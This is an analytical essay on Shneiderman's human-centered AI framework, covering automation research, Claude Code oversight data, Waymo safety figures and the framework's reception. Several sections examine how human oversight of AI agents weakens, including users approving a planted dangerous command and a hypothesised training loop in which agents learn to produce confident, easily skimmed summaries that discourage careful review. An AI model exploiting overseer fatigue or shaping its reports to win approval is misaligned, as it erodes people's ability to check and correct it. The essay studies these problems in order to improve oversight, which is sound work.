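Sadeghian and Hassenzahl argue that Shneiderman applies the principles of direct manipulation to machines they no longer suit. In their view, human-centered AI limits automation to serve people's need for autonomy, and neglects other needs such as competence and relatedness to others. They also say that it relies on human supervision, which people do badly when they are bored or out of practice. They do not expect explanations to solve these problems, because a system that explained everything as it went along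 would overwhelm its user. The user would then have what they call "pseudo-accountability", which is responsibility for something the user could not really follow.

The charge that Shneiderman merely limits automation is too strong if it is based on his chart, because the chart's preferred corner has as much automation as possible. Some of his other remarks fit the charge better. At the 2024 lecture, someone watching online asked about people setting goals and leaving the details to AI. Shneiderman objected, saying that in digital photography the human handles the details. This is hard to reconcile with his own account of the camera, in which algorithms set the aperture, focus and colour balance. If he accepts a camera handling those details, he needs to explain why a system that writes or plans should not handle details too.

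One possible reason is that a photographer can judge a photo much faster than a reader can judge a long report. If so, the limit depends on how easily people can check the machine's work, which seems sensible but has little to do with whether the machine is a tool or a counterpart.

The typewriter is harder to reconcile with Shneiderman's claim that people are the creative force and always get the credit for art and scientific papers, however powerful their instruments. With his control panel, a user chooses the subject, style and format of a story, but somebody or something else writes it. The user may fairly be held responsible for publishing the story, but has not done what an author does.

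Sadeghian and Hassenzahl do not want machines to imitate people either. They warn that delegating to something that seems human may leave users feeling less autonomous, and disappointed when it cannot do what its humanlike manner suggests. They prefer what Hassenzahl and others have called "otherware", a counterpart that is openly a machine. But they give designers much less guidance than Shneiderman does, and admit that this kind of interaction is largely unexplored.

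### Heer's tools that make suggestions

Jeffrey Heer, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, has built software that acts without being prompted but leaves the user in charge of each step. He described the approach in a 2019 paper, "Agency plus automation", and in an invited talk that year at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. In the abstract of the talk, *Agency + Automation*, he argued that concentrating on full automation means giving up a promising kind of design, in which computers enrich people's intellectual work.

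Heer's worked examples are data cleaning, data visualisation and translation. Data cleaning is a chore much like the one Licklider recorded in 1957. In *Agency+Automation* (2018), the slides for an earlier talk, Heer quotes a data scientist who spent more than half their time preparing data before doing any analysis.

Sean Kandel, Jeffrey Heer and colleagues built Data Wrangler, a program for cleaning data, in 2011. If a column holds entries such as "Reported crime in Alaska" and the user wants only the state names, they can highlight "Alaska" in one row. The program infers several operations the user might have intended, lists them in plain language, and previews what each would do to the table. The user can pick one, edit it or ignore them all. Each accepted step goes into a script that the user can read, change and run on other data.

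According to Heer's slides, the program let people specify the changes faster. It also encouraged them to use operations they could reapply on a larger scale instead of making one-off corrections by hand.

Like Maes's agents, Data Wrangler acts on guesses about what its user wants. But it previews what each guess would do and applies it only if the user accepts. This meets Shneiderman's demand for predictability better than his own control panel does, while the software still handles plenty of detail. It also partly answers Sadeghian and Hassenzahl, because the person and the program work on the same visible script instead of passing finished work back and forth. The design requires steps small enough to preview, though, and a paragraph of argument is harder to check at a glance than a column of state names.

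Heer and his colleagues brought the idea to market by founding Trifacta, a company that sold data-cleaning software. In *Agency + Automation*, Heer (2021) still presented the approach under the names of both the university and the company. Users can now ask a language model for a whole cleaning script in one sentence. A readable script and a preview are still useful, but the user has to check many steps at once that Data Wrangler would have offered one at a time.

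### Which disputes change the product

An experiment at the clothing retailer Gap came close to testing the effect of wording alone. Farach, Cambon and colleagues (2026), in *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration*, gave 388 employees the same AI assistant, Microsoft Copilot. One group learned to operate it as software, and the other to treat it as a "thought partner", like a smart intern. Each person then wrote a response to colleagues' and customers' likely concerns about AI, such as privacy and job losses. The partner training was associated with higher quality among the best documents.

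This is weak evidence that the word "partner" helped, because that group also practised revising their prompts, which might have helped whatever the AI was called. The "partner" group worked in the afternoon and the other group in the morning, and the groups differed in how many people produced a document. Nor does the result directly contradict Shneiderman, who addresses his advice to designers and says users "should feel fine" about calling their computers teammates.

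Some of the disagreement among designers is also about wording. Johnson and Vera (2019), of the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition and NASA respectively, argued that more intelligent systems need more collaborative skill. Shneiderman's view sounds like the opposite, yet what he asks of tools overlaps with what others ask of teammates. The psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues included being predictable and controllable among their requirements for a good machine teammate, and Shneiderman wants tools to be both. Engineers who followed either set of requirements would have to build many of the same displays and controls.

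Klein's list also includes negotiating with people about goals, where a teammate and a supertool would differ. If a traveller chose two flights with a short connection, a teammate might argue for a later second flight, while a supertool would display the 35-minute connection and leave the choice to the traveller. Shneiderman's interlocks can block an instruction, but they have no means of negotiating over it.

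The biggest practical difference is who plans the work. With a supertool, a person makes the plan and uses the machine when it helps. *Human Tool* (2026) reports a test of the reverse, in which an AI agent planned the workflow, tracked the constraints, and called on people only for what it could not reliably infer, such as their preferences, creative ideas and subjective judgement. People in this group produced better work with less effort than the comparison group, and felt more immersed in it.

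This challenges the advice to design AI as a tool, because the users benefited from giving up control of the plan. The researchers still call the system human-centered, since they judged it by its users' satisfaction and sense of authorship. But users can be satisfied without having control. If the agent wrongly infers what someone wants, nothing prompts it to ask, and the person may discover the mistake only when the work is finished. Letting people see and edit the plan, as Data Wrangler does with its script, would restore some of that control but also bring back some of the effort.

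## Evidence on whether people keep control of highly automated systems

Shneiderman claims that high automation and high human control can coexist. In 2020 he also predicted that designs combining the two would dramatically increase human performance and lead to wider adoption, while supporting people's mastery, creativity, responsibility and confidence in their own abilities. An experiment could disprove these predictions.

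An experiment to test Shneiderman's claim would have to vary automation and user control separately. A hospital could randomly assign patients to his four pain pump designs and compare pain, sedation and what happened when a sensor failed. If patients did better with both a trigger and automatic dosing than with either alone, the result would support the claim.

Nobody appears to have published such an experiment, for pumps or any other product. Researchers have more often varied the automation and let the person's control change with it, as Endsley and Kaber did by having a computer take over different parts of a control task. Most of the evidence therefore bears on the narrower question of whether people who keep the formal power to correct a machine also keep the skill, attention and inclination to do so.

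Shneiderman treats it as unsettled whether people keep control of highly automated systems. In the 2020 paper he raises two difficult questions: what to do about the loss of skills that people may need when automation fails, and how people can stay vigilant when they have less to do. People who studied control rooms already knew about both problems.

### The ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) examined industrial plants where engineers automate normal operation but keep an operator to monitor the system and take over if it fails. She argued that this arrangement weakens the abilities operators need for that role.

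Manual skill fades without use. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new level in a few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and corrects, making the output swing around the target. After monitoring an automated process for long enough, an experienced operator may perform like an inexperienced one. Operators also tend to take over when something has already gone wrong, which requires more skill than normal operation.

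Operators also lose their knowledge of the plant when they rarely use it, because people most easily recall what they use often. This knowledge develops only through practice and feedback, so a classroom course is a poor substitute. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of operators who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would not have those skills.

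An operator also needs to know what the plant is doing now. Operators who ran a plant by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for the process, but someone who has to step in within seconds can't do that.

Bainbridge concluded from laboratory vigilance studies that even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching a display for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. An alarm can replace constant watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Requiring operators to keep a log doesn't ensure that they pay attention, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

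A company installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better than the operator, and then asks the operator to check those decisions. Even an alert and well-practised operator can't follow the calculations as they happen and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge called this kind of checking "an impossible task". Douer and Meyer's measure of responsibility gives a similar result, because a sensible person hardly ever overrules a much better machine.

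Shneiderman cites Bainbridge as a critic of autonomy, but her argument also counts against one way of combining high automation with high human control, which is to let the machine run and give a person the power to intervene. The better the machine works, the less practice that person gets. This matters little for a phone camera, whose user never has to take over the focusing in an emergency, but much more for cars and aircraft, where control can consist mainly of being ready to step in.

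One of the studies she cites is quite favourable to Shneiderman. In 1979 Ekkers and colleagues published preliminary correlations between the features of control systems and the health and feelings of their operators. Operators of highly controllable processes had less stress, better health and a stronger sense of achievement. The link with stress and health held whether they controlled the process by hand or through adequate automatic equipment, so the amount of automation seems to have mattered less than how well they could control the process. But the correlations may only reflect that well-run plants had both better controls and happier staff, and the study measured how operators felt, which may differ from how well they worked.

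Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift, or the operators would switch the process to manual. That fits Shneiderman's view that people value mastery. Running the process manually may also have kept the operators in practice, though it was presumably less efficient.

Most of her own remedies have drawbacks as well. She suggested that operators run the process by hand briefly in each shift or, where that would be absurd, practise on a simulator. Where operators must check a computer's decisions in detail, she wanted the computer to use methods and a speed they could follow, even if other methods were more efficient. She also wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, because a good automatic controller can hide a developing fault by compensating for it until nobody can correct it. And she thought the most successful systems might need the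 most spending on training, because their operators would rarely have to intervene.

In her account, a company can have high automation and a capable operator, but it has to keep paying to maintain the operator's ability. She based her argument on other people's studies and her knowledge of industrial plants. Her paper explains how control could decay but doesn't measure how often or how quickly it does.

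### Pooled results from experiments

A 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues combined the results of many experiments on human performance with automation. According to Sadeghian and Hassenzahl's summary, automating routine tasks improved the combined performance of person and machine but only slightly reduced the workload people felt. Higher levels of automation made the work feel lighter, but people then understood the situation less well and performed worse when the automation failed.

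Whether that is a good bargain depends on how often the automation fails and how much a failure costs. If automation gains g in each hour that it works and loses L in each hour that it fails, it is worthwhile only when the share of hours with a failure is below:

g / (g + L)

If a failure loses 99 times as much as an hour of normal running gains, the automation has to work more than 99% of the time to be a net benefit. Better reliability helps it meet that threshold, but by Bainbridge's argument it may also increase the loss from each failure, because people who rarely see a failure are less prepared for one.

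Experiments that vary the level of automation can show that a higher level causes people to lose track of what is happening. They can't show whether a better display or more practice would have prevented this at the same level of automation, which is what Shneiderman would want to know. Higher automation also doesn't always have this effect. In Endsley and Kaber's experiment, people understood the situation better when the computer chose among the options.

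A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues examined whether a person working with AI does better than either would alone. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* reports that the pooled results differed by task. People with AI tended to do worse than the AI by itself on tasks that involved judging or deciding, while the combination tended to do better in creating content and formulating problems.

This fits Douer and Meyer's model, in which people contribute most when they have information the machine lacks, as a speechwriter usually does. Even checking a machine's work can do harm, as in a 1980 study Bainbridge cited, where performance was worse with a computer's help because the operator made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to the work.

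In Douer and Meyer's factory experiment, poor inspectors did much better with a good classifier than they could have done alone, but worse than the classifier by itself. Shneiderman could fairly cite the first comparison as the improvement in human performance that he promises, but the factory's owner could fairly cite the second as evidence that the inspectors were making the results worse.

So his promise can hold for the people who use a machine and still give an employer a reason to remove them. It is most likely to hold in work where the person decides what counts as a good result. In other work, each improvement in the AI makes it harder for a person and the AI together to beat the AI alone.

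### How programmers supervise an agent

In laboratory studies, researchers usually assign participants their part of a job, whereas users of AI agents can choose how closely to supervise. The software also records what those users do. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzes millions of interactions, many with Claude Code, the company's agent for writing software. By default, Claude Code asked for approval before each action, but users could switch to automatic approval and could interrupt the agent while it worked.

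| | Less experienced users | More experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% (under 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns in which the user interrupts | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

A turn is a stretch of work from the moment the agent starts until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Anthropic attributes the two increases to people supervising differently as they gain experience. Beginners check each action in advance, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when it needs correcting. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction, which accounted for 32% of interruptions.

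If that is right, these users have taken up supervisory control without being told to, and the figures lend some support to Shneiderman's claim. But Anthropic also suggests that experienced users may take on harder tasks that need more input, and that some of the rise in automatic approval may come from people gradually changing a default setting they disliked. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have differed from other users from the start.

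The larger gap is that these figures don't count the errors users missed. Interruptions in 9% of turns are evidence that users pay some attention, but they give little idea of how many mistakes went unnoticed in the other 91%.

Anthropic also looked at agents its customers had built. A person was involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% of actions on highly complex tasks, such as writing a compiler. People were thus less involved in the work that is probably harder to check. Claude classified the actions and sometimes found human involvement where there was none, so the true figures may be lower.

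Within Anthropic, Claude Code's success rate on employees' hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. This is good for control over results if employees were checking those results well. Checking is relatively easy in software because programmers can run code to see whether it works, whereas a lawyer who receives a long contract from an agent has no equivalent test.

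### Whether people notice a dangerous command

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) has better evidence on what people miss. Claude Code users approved 97% of permission prompts. Most of the actions were probably safe, and an attentive user would have approved them too, so the approval rate alone does not show that people failed to read the prompts. Testing whether they did required including a prompt that they should refuse.

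Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research company for a coding study. The testers knew the study was about coding and that they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of its real text, though the command would not actually run. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more other prompts.

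The testers worked in an artificial environment with none of their own files at risk, so ordinary users may well be more careful. Even if ordinary users refused the command three times as often as the testers, they would still approve it about 59% of the time. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it published these figures to justify replacing most approval prompts with an automatic check.

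The fall over the course of a session is harder to interpret, because it could reflect fatigue or habit, or differences between the testers. People who click through prompts quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, so unless Anthropic placed the dangerous command at random, the group that saw it later may have included more careless testers from the start.

Users behaved quite differently when Claude Code showed them a plan for the work, and rejected 39% of the plans. They may have just wanted something else rather than found a mistake, and nobody tested whether they would spot a dangerous plan. Still, the rejections suggest that people take more part in deciding what the agent should do than in deciding on a long series of individual commands. With a plan, users had control in the sense of choosing the goal and some of the steps towards it, while the permission prompts gave them only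 a veto.

Shneiderman's interface rules advise proceeding in small steps, but a designer who asks for approval of each step could end up with a user who approves everything. His rule about reversible actions looks more useful. In Anthropic's earlier sample of customers' agents, only 0.8% of actions appeared to be irreversible. A product could let most of the reversible actions go ahead, with a way to undo them, and ask for approval only when undoing would be impossible or very difficult.

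### Agents that weaken their overseers

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) extend Bainbridge's argument to AI agents in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. They sum up their position as "oversight degrades the overseer". They argue that developers tell users to review what an agent does but give them little of what they need to do it well.

An agent produces plans, reasoning, commands and results faster than anyone can read them, whereas the operator in Bainbridge's control room had too little to look at. Users are usually also trying to get their own work done at the same time, so they take shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study of experienced developers who treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

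People who take shortcuts when supervising automated systems get less practice at gathering evidence and questioning what they see, so they become worse at supervising and have more reason to take shortcuts. Beginners may never learn the work well enough to judge it. Experts are at risk too, especially when a task is slightly outside their field, as when an experienced programmer uses an agent to write code in an unfamiliar language.

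Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop through training. Developers use people's approval as a sign that an agent has done well. A tired user is more likely to approve a confident summary that is easy to skim. If developers train the agent on such approvals, it will produce more of these summaries and careful review will become less likely, whether or not developers intend this.

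Some parts of this argument have stronger support than others. Direct evidence supports the claim about shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues base the claim about loss of skill on research into other kinds of automation, users' own reports, and early studies of AI use, including one that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. They present the feedback loop as a risk that follows from how companies train models, but they don't measure it.

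Fatigue and deskilling are worth separating because they have different remedies. Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands after 50 prompts, but an afternoon is too short for programmers to lose their knowledge, and a break might have restored much of their attention. Deskilling takes longer, so a study would have to follow people over months and then test them without the AI. The rise in interruptions among Claude Code's experienced users is some evidence against a steady decline in oversight, though they could still be getting worse at the underlying work.

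Mitchell and colleagues sort their remedies into six groups.

| Group | Example | Intended effect |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic friction | The user records a view before seeing the agent's recommendation | Stops the recommendation from shaping the user's judgement |
| Decision design | The agent presents a batch of related changes for review together | Saves attention for decisions that need it |
| Behavioural monitoring | The product plants known errors to see whether the user catches them | Detects careless approval |
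| Training and exercises | The user regularly does the task without AI | Keeps up the skill needed to judge the agent's work |
| Workload and scheduling | The employer enforces breaks and rotates people between tasks | Reduces fatigue |
| Role design | Someone who benefits from approving the work does not review it | Removes a reason to approve by default |

Having people regularly work without AI follows the same idea as Bainbridge's period of hands-on control in each shift. Planting errors to see whether people catch them would make the method of Anthropic's experiment a routine check. Bainbridge opposed making a computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. But some loss of trust may be desirable when people trust agents too readily, and a product can show a bad command without running it. An employer could also use the results to rate staff, however,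 and Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance.

They also report early evidence that users dislike designs that reduce over-reliance. This is a problem for Shneiderman too, because he expects designs with high human control to spread more widely. If people choose the product that interrupts them least, the designs that best preserve their control may lose customers.

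Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that people using a search engine assess a document, while people using an agent have to authorise actions in a plan that is already under way, and that agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up. This reasonably explains why the task is harder, but it doesn't show that people will fail to adapt. Claude Code's users seem to have adapted, though their new habits may or may not be safe.

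Mitchell and colleagues accept that better explanations and records would help, but an explanation can be wrong, and it is useful only to someone with the time and knowledge to question it. Data & Society (2026), a research institute, makes a similar point about approval prompts and pause buttons in its summary of *The Oversight Fallacy*, a study based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. These safeguards work only if users can recognise a mistake and step in before its effects spread.

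Almost all of Mitchell and colleagues' remedies take time, and people use agents largely to save time. Their paper argues for a research programme and does not test the remedies, so it is unknown whether an agent with breaks, batches and planted errors would still be worth using, though this seems likely for work in which a mistake has serious consequences.

### Driverless taxis

Driverless taxis are a test of automation in which the rider does not have to be ready to step in. In 2020 Shneiderman wrote that the vision of passengers reading or sleeping while the car drove them "may be an overstatement of what is possible in the next decade". He thought the idea of full autonomy was giving way to cars with suitable human controls.

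Six years later, people can hail a car with nobody in the driver's seat in more than 10 American cities. According to Waymo, the company that runs these taxis, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo's cars | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
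| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| An airbag inflates in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

The figure for serious crashes is about 3, where human drivers would have had about 58. The company calculated these figures itself, but it used crash reports it must file with the federal regulator, and it publishes the data so that others can repeat the calculations. It also adjusts the human figures for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and leaves out freeways.

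Waymo raises the human injury crash rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that are not reported to police, which favours its cars in the comparison. Without this adjustment, its cars would still have had about 74% fewer injury crashes. Waymo does not adjust the human rates for crashes involving serious injuries or airbag deployments.

An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, supports the same conclusion. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers, counting crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police. Smart Cities Dive gives the rates for 2021 to 2024 as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

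Waymo's advantage over human drivers varied widely by place. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) lists a crash rate 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and slightly higher in Austin, where the sample was small. These figures include crashes that only damaged property, which may partly explain why they look less impressive than Waymo's own. For injury crashes alone, the study found a reduction of 81%, almost the same as Waymo's figure.

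Other drivers' behaviour does not seem to explain the result. *Rise of the machines*, the paper behind the IIHS announcement, reports that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, and were rear-ended 40% less often. The reduction was larger for the first kind of crash, which a car can do much more to prevent.

Shneiderman's forecast has proved too cautious for these cities, though it could still hold for cars that can drive anywhere. The record also weakens his view that complex tasks in changing conditions need high human control as well as high automation. City driving is such a task, and cars that their passengers don't supervise do it with far fewer injuries than human drivers do.

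Comparisons of Waymo with human drivers don't show whether the car Shneiderman hopes for by 2040 would be even safer. The human drivers in these comparisons include drunk and exhausted ones, and many presumably had older cars without modern safety features. A fairer test would compare Waymo with alert drivers on the same streets, in cars with good collision avoidance and clear controls. Neither Waymo nor the IIHS makes that comparison.

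A driverless taxi has no obvious place on Shneiderman's chart. Its passenger chooses only the destination, but so does an elevator passenger, and Shneiderman puts the elevator in the top right, where automation and human control are both high.

Some passengers care more about choosing where they go than about steering. When Waymo opened its service to everyone in Houston, it published a statement in which Raul Gallegos of the National Federation of the Blind of Texas welcomed the "better independence" the service would give blind riders. A keen driver might reasonably feel that they had lost something by not steering.

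Shneiderman also expected regional centres to take over some of the driver's control. Their staff would manage traffic, study frequent near misses and change road speeds to suit the weather. On this view, a driverless taxi could still be under high human control, exercised by people outside the car.

The crash figures can't show whether people keep control of the cars, because they don't separate the software's contribution from that of remote staff. Testing this would require records of how often staff step in, how long they have to decide, and what happens when they can't reach a car.

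The staff Shneiderman describes would control the fleet over hours and weeks, but the car would act without them in the second before a collision. At Waymo's reported rate, a car is in an injury crash about once every 1.5 million miles. Anyone who sat in a centre waiting to prevent the next one would have the sort of job that Bainbridge thought people could not do for more than half an hour. Shneiderman's staff would have more to do, since near misses are more common than crashes and the weather changes every day.

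## Reception in human-computer interaction research and in policy

Researchers who study how people work with machines mostly welcomed Shneiderman's proposal, but some doubted that it was new. In a 2020 NZ Herald article, Missy Cummings, then director of the Humans and Autonomy Laboratory at Duke University, said it "simply is not true" that his two-dimensional model was a fresh perspective, though she relied on his ideas about interfaces in her design classes. Robin Murphy, a roboticist at Texas A&M University, broadly agreed with his argument. She saw imperfections in the model and had discussed them with him, but said "I don't know anything better".

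### Whether the two dimensions were new

Cummings was right about the dimensions. In 2004 Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues at the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition in Florida distinguished two meanings of machine autonomy. Self-sufficiency is a machine's ability to do a job without help, and self-directedness is its freedom from outside control while doing the job. A capable drone that needs its pilot's approval before every turn is highly self-sufficient but has little self-directedness. A crude drone that flies wherever its software takes it is highly self-directed but has little self-sufficiency.

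Bradshaw's self-sufficiency is close to Shneiderman's automation axis, and low self-directedness looks much like high human control. The match isn't exact, because both of Bradshaw's dimensions describe the machine, while Shneiderman's human control axis describes what a person can do. A pain pump that follows the hospital's settings directs itself very little, whether or not the patient has a button. Bradshaw's dimensions would therefore group together pumps with and without a button, which Shneiderman puts in different quadrants.

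The two models also had different purposes. Bradshaw's group studied adjustable autonomy, in which a machine's freedom can change during the work. Shneiderman recommends one corner of his chart for most products. That recommendation has a stronger claim to originality than the axes, but others had made it too. Gill Pratt, head of the Toyota Research Institute, had long argued for keeping people involved in driving, and his institute was developing a driver assistance system called Guardian. Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, had backed "centaur" weapons, which need a human in control and are named after chess teams of people and programs.

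The term "human-centered AI" was not new either. Stanford University opened an institute for human-centered AI in 2018, and in 2019 Wei Xu, a human factors researcher, published a framework that combined technology, human factors and ethics.

Several groups reached Shneiderman's idea separately, which if anything makes it slightly more credible but doesn't settle whether he is right. They may all have been reading the same research on automation, though.

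Cummings also raised a more serious challenge, saying that how far people and machines collaborate should depend on how uncertain the system is and how critical its outcomes are. Her example was the nuclear reactor, where people often can't react fast enough to push in the control rods. Shneiderman already exempts control rods, along with airbags, so the two agree on that example.

Cummings and Shneiderman would disagree more about trivial tasks. A bad song wastes about three minutes of a listener's time, so Cummings's rule gives little reason to involve the listener in choosing the next one. Shneiderman wants music recommenders to have sliders, partly because he thinks people value control for its own sake.

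Her rule has its own gap, because it considers uncertainty and criticality, while the reactor example depends on reaction time. It is also unclear whether higher criticality should favor more automation or more human involvement. A possible meltdown is a reason to let the machine act alone when seconds matter, but to involve several people when there are hours to decide.

### How other researchers use the chart

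Some researchers have used the chart to sort systems in their own fields. *Human-Centred Learning Analytics and AI in Education*, which covers 108 papers, adapts the four quadrants to software for schools and universities.

| | Low automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|
| High human control | A dashboard that students or teachers can configure | An assistant that helps a teacher run a class and leaves the decisions to the teacher |
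| Low human control | A fixed report that a student can only read | Automatic grading or feedback |

This version improves on the original by allowing a single product to have features in several quadrants. A researcher can then place the automatic grader and the configurable dashboard separately, even if a school buys them together.

Sheridan and Verplank's older scale would also distinguish the two systems on the right of Shneiderman's chart. The classroom assistant makes suggestions and the teacher decides, which is roughly level 4 on the scale, while the automatic grader acts by itself. The assistant counts as highly automated because it gathers and analyses data, and as highly controllable because a person makes the decision. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens had described the same combination in their example of an air traffic control tower 20 years before Shneiderman's chart.

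The review found that papers gave human control some consideration but seldom involved students and teachers much in the design. It recommends that students help work out the "balance" between control and automation. Shneiderman had dropped that word, which implies a trade-off, from his textbook, but his followers can evidently adopt the chart and still believe in the trade-off.

*Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, Xu's introduction to a handbook, makes a more important change to the chart by calling its horizontal dimension the "degree of AI autonomy", although the axis on the chart he reproduces is labeled "Computer Automation". Xu takes the chart to show that "greater autonomy does not necessarily imply less human control".

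Automation differs from autonomy. A washing machine automates the laundry but has hardly any autonomy, because it runs a fixed program that somebody chose, whereas an AI agent chooses many of its own steps. Shneiderman claims that a machine can do more of the work while a person keeps control. Replacing "automation" with "autonomy" turns this into the claim that a machine can make more of the choices while a person keeps control, which is much harder to defend. The person can still set the goal or stop the machine, but cannot steer it.

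Bradshaw distinguishes autonomy as self-sufficiency from autonomy as freedom from outside control. Xu's version of the claim is plausible in the first sense but comes close to contradicting itself in the second.

In a table of research needs in *Human-Centered Human-AI Interaction (HC-HAII)*, Xu (2025) warns that confusing automation with autonomy can lead people to underestimate the harm AI might do. In both chapters he also classes elevators and washing machines as non-AI systems with predictable behaviour, and contrasts them with AI systems, whose output is uncertain. This weakens Shneiderman's case more than Xu acknowledges, because the elevator is one of the clearest examples of high automation with high control, and on Xu's account it is a different kind of technology from the one the chart is meant to guide. The phone camera is better evidence because it uses AI.

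Xu calls Shneiderman's worry about human-AI teaming valid but concludes that AI can be both a tool and a collaborator as long as people lead and have the final say.

### Reviews of the 2022 book

Reviewers liked the engineering advice in *Human-Centered AI* best. In *Human-Centered AI, by Ben Shneiderman*, a review for business ethicists, Killoran and Park (2024) praised the book's detail on audit trails, bias tests and interfaces that let people challenge a decision. They wrote that their field rarely sees ethical values combined so well with sound technical design.

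Killoran and Park mainly criticized Shneiderman's proposed scale for measuring how trustworthy a system is. Shneiderman admits that universal measures of human-centered outcomes are hard to establish. Many of the scale's items are subjective, such as "fairness was tested". A company could truthfully agree with that statement even if its product failed the test. Killoran and Park feared that firms might use the scale as a superficial justification for systems they had not examined properly. They considered trustworthiness, dignity and justice impossible to put on a common scale, and preferred to give designers incentives to test AI before deployment.

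The criticism of the scale is fair, but the alternative also requires measurement, because whoever rewards a company for testing must decide which tests count and what result is good enough. Simpler figures, such as the error rate for each group of users and the share of errors that staff caught, might work better than either proposal.

Killoran and Park also report that Shneiderman considers greater automation suitable for some tasks, such as identifying breast tumours, and greater user control suitable for others, such as robot-assisted surgery. Tumour identification is a bigger exception than the airbag, because a doctor has time to look at a scan. Reading scans is presumably automated because machines do it well, and if that is reason enough, there will be more exceptions as machines improve.

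Angelique Taylor, who designs robots for hospitals, reviewed Shneiderman's book in "AI Designed With Humans in Mind," published in *Issues in Science and Technology*. She shared its aims but disagreed that people should use supertools instead of robots, arguing that some jobs need a machine with a body. Her example was the Da Vinci surgical system, which works through smaller incisions than a surgeon's hands could. Shneiderman uses the same system as a model of good design, so the disagreement is mostly about whether to call it a robot.

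Taylor and Shneiderman both know the chart of automation and human control well, but they describe the Da Vinci surgical robot differently. Taylor cites it as a case of high human control and low automation, whereas Shneiderman treats surgical robots as evidence that good automation gives people finer control. Others have disagreed similarly about the spell-checker.

Taylor's more practical objection was that human-centered design is expensive. It needs software engineers, designers, policymakers and business leaders, and time for them to learn to work together. Her team interviews nurses and doctors and considers how a new robot would affect the workload on a ward. Large firms can afford this, but small ones may not be able to. She also wanted the book to give more advice on involving users, including methods such as storyboards and design fiction.

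### Four layers of governance

Shneiderman's proposals for governance go beyond the individual user. Research Features, a magazine that promotes researchers' work, describes 15 recommendations he published in 2020 for making systems reliable, safe and trustworthy. They are grouped into three levels: software teams, managers and outside overseers. His 2022 book makes government a separate, fourth level.

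| Layer | Who acts | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering team | Developers | Audit trails, bias tests, interfaces that explain decisions |
| Organisation | Managers | Hiring with safety in mind, reports of near misses, internal review boards |
| Industry | Auditors, insurers and professional bodies | Certification, compensation, voluntary standards |
| Government | Legislators and regulators | Regulation, funding for research on responsible use |

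The layers are meant to catch different failures. A team can test a component thoroughly, but no single team sees all of a self-driving car or a hospital records system, which combines chips, training data, web services and maintenance from many suppliers. Shneiderman therefore wants independent reviewers to examine the complete system and its failures. Any of these parts may change from one day to the next, so a certificate can go out of date quickly, and a product audited once a year may no longer match the version that was certified.

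According to the article, an industry is unlikely to implement all 15 recommendations, and each still needs research to validate it. Shneiderman expects widespread adoption to take decades.

These layers extend "human control" beyond the user to engineers, managers, investigators and regulators. Most of their influence comes before or after an incident. An audit trail, for example, helps investigators prevent future accidents but not the one it records. The layers therefore supplement the user's control but can't replace it when somebody has to act at once.

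### The "human-centric" wording of the OECD and the G20

The magazine that later ran Taylor's review printed two replies to Shneiderman's 2021 essay under the title *Maintaining Control Over AI*. In the first, an organisation that had rated national AI policies against democratic values pointed out that "human-centric" is a core goal of the OECD's AI principles and the G20's AI guidelines, and that more than 50 countries had endorsed them. The organisation said that efforts to develop AI policy "reflect Shneiderman's intuition".

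"Reflect" is an appropriately cautious word, because the policies came before Shneiderman's two-dimensional framework, so the framework can't have caused them. The OECD adopted its principles in May 2019, and the G20 followed in June. An expert group advising the European Commission also put human agency and oversight first among its requirements for trustworthy AI that year. Shneiderman's earlier work on interfaces may have had some diffuse influence on the people who wrote these policies, but there is no evidence of that in the reply. Convergence is the simpler explanation, since governments worried about automated decisions had their own reasons to want people in charge.

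The OECD also uses "human-centred" more broadly than Shneiderman does. Its human-centred values include human rights, fairness, privacy and the rule of law. A bank could meet most of these with a credit-scoring system that treats applicants fairly and protects their data but gives them no control. To be human-centered in Shneiderman's sense, the system would also have to let applicants see how a decision was made and do something about it.

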